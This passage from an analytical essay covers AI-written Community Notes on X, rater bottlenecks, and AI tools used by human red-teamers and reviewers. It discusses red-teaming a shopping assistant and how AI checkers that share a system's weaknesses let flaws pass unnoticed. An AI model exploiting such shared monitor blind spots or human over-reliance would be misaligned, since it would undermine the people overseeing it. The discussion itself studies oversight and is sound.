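The R Street Institute's evaluation covers the first seven months, when 24 active AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. X published 18.0% of these, compared with 8.9% of human notes. When raters reached a verdict, they found 88.8% of AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes. Both differences help explain why AI notes needed only about a third as many ratings per published note.

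These averages aren't directly comparable, because AI writers could write only about posts that users had already flagged, while people could write about any post. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, X published 18% of the human notes and 13% of the AI notes, but most of the human notes had arrived earlier and so had more time to collect ratings. AI notes therefore seem at least as acceptable to raters as human ones, but their lead is probably smaller than in R Street's figures.

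Raters have caught some serious errors. CJR describes an AI note that said Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, when he was serving a second term. Raters kept it off the site. But other contributors can see a note before raters approve it. In October 2025, an AI program wrongly wrote that a video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but people shared screenshots of it, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that has since disappeared.

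### Who runs the AI writers

DiResta (2026) reports in *Briefing* that X itself ran six accounts that wrote more than 90% of all AI notes in September, and 55% of all the notes the public could see. Before this became known in the autumn, Indicator had attributed the AI notes to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers" in May, and R Street had also believed that small operators ran the most productive programs.

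Twitter created the system largely so that the company would not make decisions about misinformation itself. People still decide which notes appear, but X's program now heavily influences which ones they judge. During four weeks in June, it produced about 240,000 drafts. Automatic filters, some trained on earlier ratings, rejected most of these, and the program submitted only about 40,000. About 3,600 were shown publicly. The program also monitors incoming ratings and can withdraw a note after as few as three of them.

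The filters save volunteers a lot of time. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, the program wrote 52% of visible notes in June but used only 22% of all ratings. But a filter that predicts what raters will like may also discard an accurate note that they would have disliked at first, and raters cannot correct this mistake because they never see the draft.

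X's engineers say the program gets no private access to the system and follows the same rules as outside programs. DiResta replies that it still has advantages few outsiders could afford, because X can use its own AI models and search its own posts for free. About 9% of the program's notes reach the public if deleted notes are included, which is no better than the other leading AI writers.

### Does rating become the bottleneck?

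AI programs can write far more notes than people can rate. Li and colleagues foresaw that raters might become overloaded, and R Street calls raters' attention "the binding constraint". Of the notes still awaiting a verdict in June, 54% had fewer than the ten ratings that a note needs in practice to be published.

Another X feature asks even more of people. Since February 2026, X's chatbot Grok has drafted some notes that contributors can both rate and suggest changes to. De and colleagues studied these "collaborative notes" on 10,600 posts. Human feedback made the notes more helpful, especially when contributors challenged the draft's main claim. But collaborative notes reached the public less often than notes written by people or programs alone, largely because they got too few ratings. Many were about posts that had no other notes, so these posts may also have interested fewer people.

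So far, however, AI writers have not overwhelmed the raters. DiResta reports that 88% of notes are waiting for more ratings, but this share has hardly changed in three years. X's engineers say that the number of notes reaching the public each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Raters have coped partly because X limits how many notes each AI program can submit. Without a limit, anyone with enough computing power could fill the queue. A new program can submit ten notes a day, and can work up to 500 only if its notes do well with raters.

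R Street identified 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings for a verdict, and estimated that 6,193 more notes would reach the public if people rated them all. This estimate is probably too high because it assumes that neglected notes are as good as those that got enough ratings. People may have ignored many of the neglected notes because the posts did not seem to need correcting. R Street also estimated that volunteers had already spent about 6,900 hours rating AI notes as unnecessary.

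More ratings also won't help when people disagree about the subject. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) gives an example from DiResta, who built an AI program to correct false claims about American elections. After influencers claimed that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, people and programs wrote notes citing the evidence against the claim, but none of the notes got enough agreement to appear.

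R Street suggests adding AI raters, with less weight than human ones, to sort through the queue. This would save time but weaken the principle on which Li and colleagues base their whole plan. Their own suggestions leave the verdict with people. One is to have two AI programs argue for and against a note, so that a rater does not start from nothing. Another is to reuse an approved note when the same false claim appears elsewhere. This could save the most time, because one set of ratings would cover hundreds of posts, but a program could easily attach the note to a joke or a post that only resembles the original.

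### Giving human auditors AI tools

People who test an AI system for faults can also use AI for part of the work. In Park and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, AI tools more than tripled students' success rate in attacking a shopping assistant.

The attacks the tools suggested seem to have helped. Students tried a wider range of attacks with the tools, and 24 said the suggestions included ideas they might not have had themselves. But six said the examples narrowed their thinking, and 35 of the 71 students had no success with or without the tools.

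The students made the final decisions, but they exercised less judgement than the researchers intended. Park and colleagues report that one tool flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, and that the students chose the same category of failure as the tool in 96% of those cases. They submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without changing a word. One student said of this part of the work, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". The students did not accept everything the tool flagged, and counted only 51 of the exchanges as successful attacks. But they rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity with the tools and 14% without them. Some of the rise in success may therefore have come from the tools making the same kind of answer look worse, and no independent expert judged the exchanges.

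An organiser who wants people's own judgement could ask for it before showing them the program's verdict. This would take longer, but it would also show how often their judgements differ from the program's. Using AI to suggest tests seems safer than using it to suggest verdicts, because a tester can ignore a bad test idea without letting a flaw through.

### When the checker shares the fault

The shopping assistant and the tools that helped students test it all ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. If the model wrongly classified a herbal supplement as safe, the assistant might recommend it and the checking tool might approve the recommendation. Professionals interviewed by Park and colleagues raised this problem, and also worried that AI-written attacks would become too similar. One said, "Our jobs are to manage the red teaming agents", meaning that someone has to test the AI agents that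 do the testing.

A checking program can do more harm than good if people rely on it. Suppose an AI system gives 100 flawed answers, and reviewers without help would find 50 of them. A good checking program flags 80. If reviewers also keep looking for themselves and find half of the remaining 20, together they catch 90. Now suppose the program has the same weaknesses as the system and can't detect 40 of the flaws. If it flags 80% of the other 60, it catches 48. Reviewers who simply accept its results will do slightly worse than they would have done alone, and will probably feel more confident.

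In the sampling formula, the number of checks needed rises as $d$ falls. No number of checks will be enough to catch a flaw that the program never notices if people accept its verdicts.

Using a model from another company should help, but different models can still have the same weakness. DiResta found that many state and local government websites block automated programs, so an AI writer often cannot read an official correction until a journalist repeats it. A blocked program has this problem whichever company made it, but a person can open the page. People also find subjects that AI writers miss. In June, more than a quarter of the posts that got a helpful human note had not appeared even in the widest selection of posts that X offers to AI writers.

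AI screening could still help volunteers oversee much more output. If a program read all billion answers a day and flagged the most suspicious 1 in 10,000, people would have 100,000 left to check. That would take about 8,300 hours a day, twice the time that Community Notes raters give, which is difficult but no longer absurd. To find flaws the program misses, the organiser would also need people to check a random sample of the answers it had passed, without knowing that it had passed them. If 1 in 10,000 of those answers had a particular flaw and people noticed it half the time, another 5,000 hours of checking would give them a good chance of finding it.
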